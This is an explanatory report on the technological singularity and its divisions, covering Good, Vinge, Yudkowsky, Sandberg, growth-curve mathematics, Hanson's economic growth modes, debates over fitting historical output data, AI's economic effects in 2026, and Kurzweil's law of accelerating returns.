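# The Singularity as a series of transitions, and disruptive singularities

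## What the Singularity means and how it has been divided

The technological singularity, or simply the Singularity, is a hypothetical break in history when technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, outruns human understanding or control. Most writers on the subject treat it as one event that still lies ahead. Some futurists, economists and historians instead divide it into several jumps in economic growth, separate breaks in different areas of life, or steps by which machines take over the work of improving machines. A few describe disruptive singularities in single industries, in which a fast-improving technology overtakes the established one. That term has no agreed definition and no associated school of thought. The Singularity itself is only somewhat better defined, and much of the disagreement over how to divide it goes back to its origins.

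### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word comes from *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the remark in one sentence, without a date, and it does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function of complex numbers comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, but Ulam did not explain whether von Neumann meant the term in this strict sense.

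The British statistician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism, which he first sketched in 1962. He reasoned that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one to match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one (Good, 1962). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave a shorter version of the argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention people would ever need to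 make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good acknowledged the objection that a machine only as intelligent as a person is hardly worth building, since people are cheaper to produce. He accepted that people were cheaper, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost of such a machine would make it ultraintelligent. The suddenness of his intelligence explosion depends largely on this guess about costs. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

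Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. By his own account, in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *Omni* magazine the following January, he compared the arrival of such intelligence to the centre of a black hole, an intellectual transition that nobody on this side can see through. He gave the example of an author who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead and needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. As he read the obituary, von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress that had become too advanced to follow, whereas Vinge meant the result of creating something smarter than human beings.

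Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, set out four routes to that result:

- Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
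- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware. Because hardware had improved steadily, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. The world would then have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up."

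### Three schools and nine meanings

Later writers used "Singularity" for so many things that some began to classify its meanings. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating change school holds that technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by the recent past underestimate future change. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which let forecasters predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. Yudkowsky identified this school with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines the Singularity as a "future period" of very rapid change. The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky identified with Vinge, holds that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything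 about that future, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing at its level. The intelligence explosion school, that of Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

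Although the schools' core claims support one another, their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the long-run doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The event horizon school holds that this period cannot be predicted, and the intelligence explosion school expects AI to make progress faster than Moore's law implies.

Yudkowsky's scheme works better for classifying claims than people, because one person can belong to more than one school. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, places Vinge equally in the event horizon and intelligence explosion schools. Vinge himself calls the intellectual runaway the essence of the Singularity, which supports this placement. Danaylov's own working definition, an "event, or sequence of events" at or shortly after the birth of strong AI, leaves open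 whether the Singularity is one event or several.

Anders Sandberg divides the term more finely in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, which lists nine meanings in use. The right-hand column below, added for this report, gives the kind of thing each meaning describes.

| Meaning | Content | Process or point |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Process |
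| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of the next technology | Process |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop | Process |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A mind far beyond the human level comes into existence | Point |
| Prediction horizon | Beyond some date, people today cannot foresee events | Point, relative to the observer |
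| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Transition, possibly repeated |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Process ending at a point |
| Inflexion point | Growth is at its fastest and begins to slow | Point |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress goes to infinity in finite time | Point |

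Whether the Singularity is a point or a process affects how it can be divided. A point has a date, while a process has a speed and a duration, and people can be in the middle of it without agreeing when it began. The processes and points also don't have to occur together. In Sandberg's simplest model, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises along a straight line. Although nothing accelerates, the change looks sudden to human observers when machines pass through the fairly narrow range of human intelligence.

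Public usage in 2026 shifts between the two senses of the word, a point in time and a long process. In July, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted the head of OpenAI as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". In December, Altman put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). These remarks contradict each other if the singularity is a point in time, but can just about both be true if it is a long process with a vague beginning. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says we are in the "foothills", as reported in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that future generations will identify any single moment as the Singularity.

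### Three curves, and why only one breaks down

Claims about acceleration are easier to judge if we distinguish three kinds of growth. Here, X is the size of something and X′ is its rate of change.

In exponential growth, X′ = rX, a quantity grows in proportion to its size, so its doubling time stays constant. Logistic growth, X′ = r(K − X)X, adds a ceiling K. The quantity grows almost exponentially at first, slows after a midpoint and levels off towards K, forming an S-curve. Hyperbolic growth has stronger feedback. For example, when X′ = rX², doubling the quantity also doubles its percentage growth rate, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

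The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 in year 50. The exponential one is 2^(t/50), the hyperbolic one is 100/(100 − t), and the logistic one has a ceiling of 5.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4 | no value | 3.2 |
| 200 | 16 | no value | 4.6 |

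For the first fifty years, an observer with rough data could hardly tell the two quantities apart. The hyperbolic quantity then takes 25 years to double a second time and 12.5 years to double a third time. The sum of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on never exceeds 100 years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings before year 100. In year 100 it requires dividing by zero, and that date is its finite-time singularity. Exponential growth, though often called explosive, has no such date because every doubling takes the same amount of time, so the quantity is finite in every year.

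Feedback weaker than a square can also produce a singularity. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that a finite-time singularity appears whenever the growth rate rises with any positive power of size, however small. Sandberg takes two equations from the roboticist Hans Moravec that differ only slightly but have different outcomes. If X′ = (1 + log X)X, X grows very fast but remains finite at every date, whereas squaring the logarithm makes X reach infinity at a definite time. Historical data are far too rough to distinguish such similar equations.

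Hardly anyone believes in a literal infinity. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen went further and argued that a theory of knowledge is plausible only if it does not produce infinite knowledge in finite time. In their simple model, only exponential growth meets this condition. Sandberg replies that the condition is too strict for a simplified model, which can describe the present well and still fail later, when factors it leaves out become important. Physicists similarly treat singularities in their theories of gravity as signs of where the theory stops applying. Johansen and Sornette also interpret a finite-time singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, comparable to a phase transition in matter.

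World population is the classic case. According to Johansen and Sornette, it took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 to 600 million, then 123 years to go from one billion to two, and 47 years from two billion to four. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to such data, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, but the population had stopped following the curve long before, since its growth rate peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1970.

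Johansen and Sornette kept the idea of a singularity but changed its date. One of their fits to the population figures put it near 2078, and a more elaborate fit, which allows for oscillations around the trend, put it at 2052, plus or minus ten years. This wide spread suggests that the data are better evidence of past acceleration than of when it must end. They took the slowdown since 1970 as a sign that the change of regime had already begun. They may be right, but their interpretation is hard to test, because continued acceleration would also have counted as evidence for the singularity.

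### Ways of dividing it

If a finite-time singularity only marks where one regime gives way to another, history may contain more than one. Sequential accounts place several singularities or comparable transitions one after another. The economist Robin Hanson identifies hunting, farming and industrial eras in estimates of world output, each with its own growth rate. Sandberg writes that Hanson's is the only model he reviewed that predicts several singularities in the past. Other sequential accounts are based on dated lists of major events, on crises that growing cities must escape by innovating, or on biological evolution. The evolutionary accounts use the model of a metasystem transition, in which a higher level of control joins separate systems into one, as when single cells came to form bodies.

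Parallel accounts divide the Singularity by area of life. The writer Calum Chace, for example, uses "economic singularity" for the point when machines leave most people unable to earn a living by working. Machines could reach that point without surpassing the best human scientists, and they could in principle surpass those scientists while plenty of paid work remained. Separate singularities may therefore occur decades apart or in the same year.

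A third way to divide the Singularity is by the capability of the machines. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument LessWrong summarises, treats human-level AI, greater-than-human AI and superintelligence as separate steps that each need defending. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides by the feedback loops that AI takes over: software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since each round requires only training new models. Chip production will probably come last, because each round requires new factories. An explosion might run on the software loop alone, or it might need two loops or all three.

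Disruptive singularities are the smallest unit. A single technology usually follows an S-curve, so a break in one industry need not lead to anything larger, though it may still be part of something larger. François Meyer and Jacques Vallee argued in 1975 that growth in fields such as power, manufacturing and typesetting had been faster than exponential, probably hyperbolic, and that the overall curve consisted of smaller logistic curves for individual technologies. On that view, overall growth can accelerate even though each technology levels off, as long as new ones arrive quickly enough.

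Yudkowsky complained that many definitions of the Singularity lack separate premises and conclusions. For instance, defining it as the date when progress is fastest does not explain why that date should matter. The same complaint applies to any scheme for dividing the Singularity, so each scheme should explain why its divisions matter.

The idea of a series of accelerating transitions depends on what counts as a transition and what is supposed to accelerate. If a transition is a lasting change in the growth rate of the world economy, a second economist can look for it in the same figures. "Major event" is a looser criterion, because whoever compiles the list can usually add one or leave one out. Population, output, the capability of machines and the frequency of important inventions are also different quantities. Population growth slowed after 1970, while computer hardware kept improving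 at the steady pace that impressed Vinge.

Accounts of the Singularity also differ in how easily they can be shown to be wrong. Von Foerster's curve was easy to test because it gave a quantity, a formula and a day. Vinge's account was fairly testable because he named a sign that would count against it, a levelling off in hardware performance. Lists of past turning points are harder to test, for reasons Sandberg gives: more records survive from recent times, recent events seem more important, and people who expect a singularity are more inclined to fit curves that contain one. He adds a limit that most affects the best-known versions of the idea, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon. Both would depend on minds that did not exist during the period the data cover, so historical growth rates can probably neither support nor refute them.

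## Hanson's sequence of economic growth modes

Robin Hanson calls the hunting, farming and industrial eras growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunting era and about every 1,000 years in the farming era, and it doubles about every 15 years in the industrial era. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted these modes to estimates of world output over two million years. He presented the idea to engineers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, where he called the switches between modes "singularities".

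Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a break in trend, not infinite growth. Growth within each mode is exponential. Between modes, the growth rate jumped by a factor of 60 to 250, and each transition took much less time than a single doubling in the old mode. The change to farming took a few millennia, and the change to industry took a few centuries. Projections from the old growth rate would soon have been badly wrong.

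### Fitting two million years of output

Nobody measured world output until the last century or two, so Hanson relied on a reconstruction by the economic historian Bradford De Long. For most of history people lived close to subsistence and extra output mainly fed extra people, so De Long could estimate rough totals from population. Hanson replaced De Long's earliest figures, which came from a single forty-year-old source, with two population estimates that fit more recent genetic evidence: about 10,000 people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

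Hanson first modelled output as a sum of exponentials, as if several economies existed side by side, each growing at its own rate. In this model, a fast-growing sector can be too small to notice for a long time. Suppose a farming economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and an industrial sector of size 1 doubles every 15. After 50 years industry is about 1% of the size of farming, and after a century it is about 9%. It overtakes farming soon after year 150, and by year 300 it is more than 800 times as large. The growth rate of the whole economy has jumped, even though industry has grown at the same rate throughout.

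A sum of four exponentials matched the data with an average error of 1.8%. The best simple hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. However, one of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, doesn't correspond to any obvious era. It seems to be there only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a simple sum allows.

Hanson therefore tried a formula that economists use for combining inputs, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

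C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's contribution, y is the new mode's, and a controls how sharply the new mode replaces the old one. When a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. A very large a gives an instant switch to the larger mode, while an a close to 0 gives a very slow transition. The CES version needs only three modes and has a slightly smaller average error (1.7%) with the same number of adjustable parameters.

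| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest from, sum | Doubling time, CES | Largest from, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unexplained term | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson estimated the parameter *a* at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. A value above 1 means that the modes mostly replace each other, which makes sense for hunting and farming because they competed for the same land and labour. A value below 1 means that the modes support each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and farmers adopted much industrial technology.

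The difference between a sharp and a smooth transition is easier to see in the growth rate. Under the CES formula, total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weight on the new mode is y^a/(x^a + y^a). With Hanson's estimates, the weight on farming rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 2,400 years, and the weight on industry makes the same rise in about 430. But the transition to farming was sharp relative to the economy it replaced, and the transition to industry was smooth, because 2,400 years is about 1% of a hunting doubling time, whereas 430 years is nearly half a farming doubling time.

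The CES version also awkwardly implies that much of today's non-farming economy belongs to the "old" mode, because industry does not become the larger contribution until 2020. Hanson looked for something that was growing at an industrial pace before the economy as a whole was, and found science as a candidate. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that the industrial mode is a new way of creating and spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists.

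Later figures count against the CES version, which Hanson preferred. That version implies that growth should still be speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, and that world output should have doubled in about 13 years at the start of this century. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that the doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

### A doubling time of weeks

Dividing each doubling time by the next gives a rough version of Hanson's forecast. The drop from 250,000 years to 1,000 was a speed-up of 250, and the drop from 1,000 to 15 was a speed-up of about 67. A similar jump would cut today's doubling time of 15 years, or about 5,480 days, to between 22 and 82 days. The world economy would then grow about 22-fold in a year at the slow end of this range and about 100,000-fold at the fast end.

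Hanson's own figures are lower because he starts from the 6.3 years of the CES version. He gets 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past jump the next one resembles. The May 2000 version of the paper therefore predicts a doubling time in "weeks, not years". The abstract of a later version changes this to "days, not years" and adds that the record only "weakly suggests" it. His IEEE Spectrum article gives a week to a month. He seems to have started from about six years there too, since dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months.

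The plain sum of exponentials gives a much wider range of doubling times for the next economy, from about 18 days to four years. It counts the unexplained 58-year term as a mode, and the jumps on either side of that term are small. Whether the forecast is for doubling in weeks or in years therefore depends largely on how one treats that term.

Hanson estimates when the jump might come by counting doublings. In his 2008 article, the hunting economy had doubled nine times, the farming economy seven times and the industrial economy ten times so far. If eras last for similar numbers of doublings, the next transition is overdue. The CES version gave sample dates of 1976 and 1996, both already past when he revised the paper. He got a later date, 2072, by comparing industry with the growth of animal brains, which he treats as an earlier mode that doubled 16 times. Counting only each mode's own doublings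 while it was the largest gave 2067 and 2075.

Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth that occurred. The CES version forecast only 22-fold growth, because it put the crossover to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. Because the change to industry was well under way by 1900, the 35-fold forecast doesn't show that the method can predict a transition that has yet to begin.

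If the next transition comes, Hanson expects it to be quick. In a blog post, *Flexible Law Wins*, he reasons that past transitions took no more than about a quarter of the previous doubling time, which suggests around five years for the next one. Because existing laws would get in the way of such rapid change, he expects the largest gains to go to places that can rewrite their rules quickly, and thinks it matters less where the new technology originates.

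### Why writing and computers did not change the mode

In Hanson's account, fire, writing and computers did not change the growth mode, though they appear on many lists of historical milestones. He attributes this to diminishing returns in his IEEE Spectrum article. A tractor or a building depends on so many parts that even a very large improvement in one usually improves the whole only a little. Personal computers doubled in power every couple of years for the same price, yet people who used them for word processing noticed only small gains. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so its growth should be smoother still. Hanson found no acceleration in output figures for 1950 to 2003 that he could trace to a particular technology.

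The size of an industry also limits how much a breakthrough in it can affect the whole economy. Hanson's example is advanced nanotechnology. He thought it would at most make manufacturing equipment much cheaper, and manufacturing was then less than 10% of US output. A disruptive singularity in one industry can therefore leave the world economy's growth rate almost unchanged.

Hanson suggests that a faster mode may have to wait until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. It then begins when something removes an obstacle to a strong feedback loop. In another post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he stresses that this must be rare. Thousands of factors affect growth, so there are millions of possible loops among them, but he counts only about five mode changes since the early universe. He therefore thinks that describing a plausible loop does not give enough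 reason to expect a new mode, and he applies this objection to the intelligence explosion as well.

Hanson's own candidate for the cause of the next transition is a substitute for human labour. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so replacing labour would affect far more of the economy than improving any single industry. Factories can double their stock of equipment in a few weeks or months, but new equipment is of little use without workers, and people take much longer to raise and train. If factories could also make the workers, this limit would disappear. In 2008 Hanson expected the substitute to be whole brain emulation, a computer model built from a scan of a particular person's brain. The leading AI systems of 2026 work differently, but his economic argument requires only machines that do most important mental tasks as well as people.

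One objection is that machines have been replacing workers for centuries without any such jump. Hanson answers by picturing a landscape where each point is a task and the sea covers the tasks that machines do best. As machines improve, the water rises, covering some jobs but making the remaining dry land more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and raised that of car designers. So far the gains have outweighed the losses. But if many human jobs lie at about the same height, a small further rise would flood most of them at once.

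The economic theory behind this is fairly standard. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, final version 2026), Trammell and Korinek start from the equation Y = AK, where Y is output, K is the stock of machines, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If one machine could build eight in a year, and all output went into new machines, the stock would double about every month. If A also rises, growth becomes faster than exponential. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions.

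However, their analysis shows how far this is from a doubling time of weeks. In their example, where the economy needs land as well as machines and land earns 5% of income, full automation raises long-run growth from about 1.5 times the rate of technical progress to 20 times. If technical progress stayed at 1% a year, the economy would grow by about 20% a year and double every three and a half years. Growth could be faster for a while, until land became scarce relative to machines. But to keep doubling every few weeks, the economy would also need much faster technical progress, perhaps from AI that improves AI.

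### One smooth curve instead of steps

Other researchers see a single, continuous acceleration in the same history. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that the growth rate had tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. In his model, more people have more ideas, and better techniques feed more people. He tested it on population estimates going back a million years. A reader pointed out in a forum discussion of Roodman's essay that the fit lasts until perhaps two centuries ago, when people who became richer stopped having more children, and that Kremer adjusted the model to allow for this. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also reports a roughly proportional relationship in De Long's output figures, which are much the same figures Hanson used to build his sequence of growth modes.

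Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit a single curve. He used output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and assumed that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and follows Kremer's rule if B is 1. He estimated B at about 0.55, which is high enough for a finite-time singularity and means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. He also included random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention could shift the whole later path. When the model starts from 2019 output, the median date at which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives 2047.

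Roodman also used the model to test whether the Industrial Revolution was a real break or a random bump on a smooth curve. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated what came next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. When he repeated this for 1870 and 1913, actual output was again above the 90th percentile, even though the model now included the earlier surge. All four results since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered evenly. Instead, growth jumped in the nineteenth century and has recently been slower and steadier than the curve implies. This favours Hanson's steps, and in a reply to a critic Roodman accepted that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

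Supporters of the smooth curve can explain why growth has recently been steady. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the researcher Tom Davidson notes that, in the most plausible models, new ideas become harder to find. Steady growth then requires an exponentially growing population, and accelerating growth requires extra output to produce extra people. That link broke when richer families stopped having more children, so it is unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880. Machines that could do human work would restore the link, because extra output could then produce extra workers. Such machines are therefore a candidate for the cause of the next acceleration under both the smooth curve and Hanson's steps.

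The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve on statistical grounds, in comments on Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He objected that three exponentials have more adjustable parameters than one curve and so ought to fit better, yet they fit the data after 1500 very badly. He thought people took the steps seriously mainly because they had grown up with stories of an agricultural and an industrial revolution. Ben Garfinkel replied that the eras differ in kind. For instance, nomadic foragers can hardly accumulate capital, and farming societies got most of their energy from plants and muscles. He also would not expect a worldwide transition to follow a neat sum of exponentials, since new techniques spread unevenly between countries. Garfinkel's reply makes the idea of steps more plausible, but it weakens Hanson's version, which depends on neat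 exponentials.

Both readings may lead to a finite-time singularity. Suppose each mode lasts for ten doublings and each doubling time is a hundredth of the one before. Industry then lasts 150 years, the next mode a year and a half, and the one after that about five days. Infinitely many modes would fit into less than 152 years, which makes the series a finite-time singularity too. Roodman made this point about Hanson's series. Hanson thinks an infinite series is unreasonable and expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

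### Ancient data and a sample of two

Both readings depend on figures for the distant past that may be little better than guesses. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. His regression on population up to 1700 gave a range of −0.2 to 0.5 for the exponent, so he could not rule out plain exponential growth. Christiano accepted much of this. The usual figures show faster growth after AD 1 than before it, but he noted that if the population estimate for AD 1 were off by a factor of 1.5, the comparison would be seriously affected. Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend.

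Garfinkel criticized the smooth curve, but Hanson's steps have a similar problem. Hanson has only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, and the study he took them from says only that it "cannot reject exponential growth" over the period. A series of booms and collapses could fit the same two estimates. The 250-fold jump to farming is therefore the ratio of a fairly rough growth rate to an extremely rough one. Garfinkel suspects that growth in earlier eras was irregular, with some upper limit on its speed.

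The modern era, for which the data are much better, is the subject of a separate dispute. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by steady amounts, not steady percentages. A rise from 100 to 101 is 1%, but a rise from 200 to 201 is only 0.5%, so growth of this kind slows in percentage terms. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that the data favour this model even when the analysis starts by assuming it is unlikely. Total output also depends on population and capital, so the result does not directly refute Hanson, but it casts doubt on the idea that each era has a natural, constant growth rate. For the distant past, Philippon also describes periods of steady additive growth with breaks between them, which leaves room for rare transitions.

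Even with perfect data, two transitions are very few to infer a pattern from. Farming and industry may just be two important events with unrelated causes. Someone in the farming era who knew only about the jump from hunting, and expected another 250-fold speed-up, would have predicted a doubling time of four years. The actual figure was about 15. Being off by a factor of about four is not bad for a forecast of this kind, but this is the only such test available.

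Hanson replies that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the patterns we have. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky similarly sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern, and treats Hanson's forecast as a best guess in case they do. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* makes a weaker claim, which doesn't depend on a pattern. It argues that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise, because growth has risen greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands. The historical record gives some reason to think that growth could jump again, but very little reason to expect a doubling time of two weeks in particular.

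### Growth in 2026

So far, the AI boom has barely changed economic growth. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated its effect on the United States using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but most of this money went on imports, which do not add to US output. The buildout had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These figures are one-off increases in the level of output since mid-2024, not increases in annual growth.

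Furman's simulation measures spending on AI but not any increase in what workers can produce with it, which is what Hanson's theory is about. Furman believes a small increase has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects on productivity so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

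The scale of the investment is not a sign of a new mode either. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that it will average about 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the country's canal, railway, electrification or motorway booms, all of which fell within Hanson's industrial mode. Rapid progress in a single technology also need not speed up the whole economy. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that computing power became about 100 million times cheaper in half a century while the US economy kept growing at around 2% a year.

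Economists disagree about whether AI will be different. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, discusses a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Jones and Tonetti expect "weak links", the tasks that remain hard to automate, to hold back the rest of the economy. Hanson's argument about tractors and buildings is much the same, but he expects these remaining tasks to be automated at nearly the same time once machines reach the plateau of human jobs.

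Ordinary growth in 2026 is not strong evidence against Hanson, because in his model a new growth mode arrives with very little warning. In one Hanson scenario, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the world's growth rate by 6%, for example from 4.7% to 5.0% a year. The year before, the effect is less than a tenth as large. Within six years after 2041, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

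An earlier sign would be a sector already growing at roughly the new pace, and computing for AI may be an example. Trammell and Korinek report that the capacity of the world's Nvidia chips, the main hardware for AI, has doubled about every ten months for six years. But Hanson warns that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down when the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. Spending on data centres and their equipment is already about 2.5% of US GDP. Five more doublings would bring it to about 80% of today's GDP, so the boom will have to slow down fairly soon unless the rest of the economy speeds up too.

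## Historical milestones at ever shorter intervals

Hanson left fire, writing and computers out of his series of growth modes because none of them changed how fast the world economy grew. Other writers list such events and measure the time between them. Their dated lists, or milestone series, usually begin with the origin of the galaxy or of life and end near the year 2000. The intervals shrink from billions of years to a few decades, and a curve through them reaches infinity at a date close to our own time. Ray Kurzweil takes this pattern as a sign that the Singularity is coming. Several people who have studied the lists think the pattern shows that acceleration is about to end or has already ended.

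### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that the intervals should shrink because evolution, whether of organisms or of technology, uses the results of one stage to create the next. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, for example, so better computers speed up the design work. This feedback produces exponential growth. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work further and shortens the doubling time.

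No single technology can grow like this for long. Each method follows an S-curve, levelling off as it nears its limits, and then a different method takes over. Kurzweil's main example is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, ranked by speed per $1,000. The machines used five methods in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed for a given price doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law described only the fifth method. Kurzweil expected it to stop holding by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

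One objection is that exponential growth runs out of resources, as it did when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that evolution's resources, its own accumulated tools and the variety of its surroundings, are relatively unbounded. He accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but thinks that limit is more than a century away. His reply explains why a new method might appear when an old one reaches its limits, but not why it must appear in time. He relies mostly on the four times one computing technology has replaced another to support that claim.

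Kurzweil also gives a simple mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If computers speed up the growth of that knowledge in proportion to their power, then W′ = cW, and W grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, then W′ = ce^(kt)W, and the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (His printed solution is slightly wrong, because its exponent grows only with the square of time, but his assumptions do lead to this "double exponential".) A double exponential is finite at every date, so the law of accelerating returns has no finite-time singularity. Kurzweil says that growth will stay finite but seem infinite to people who cannot keep up.

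Ray Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. It follows from the claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He seems to count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, since a smooth curve gives about 15,000 years. Nobody has defined the unit behind both figures, a year of progress, so two people could not measure it separately and compare their results.

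### Six epochs and one Singularity

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) applies the same idea to all of cosmic history, which it divides into six epochs. The information-processing methods of each epoch are created using those of the previous one.

| Epoch | Main store of information |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns |
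| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines combined |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

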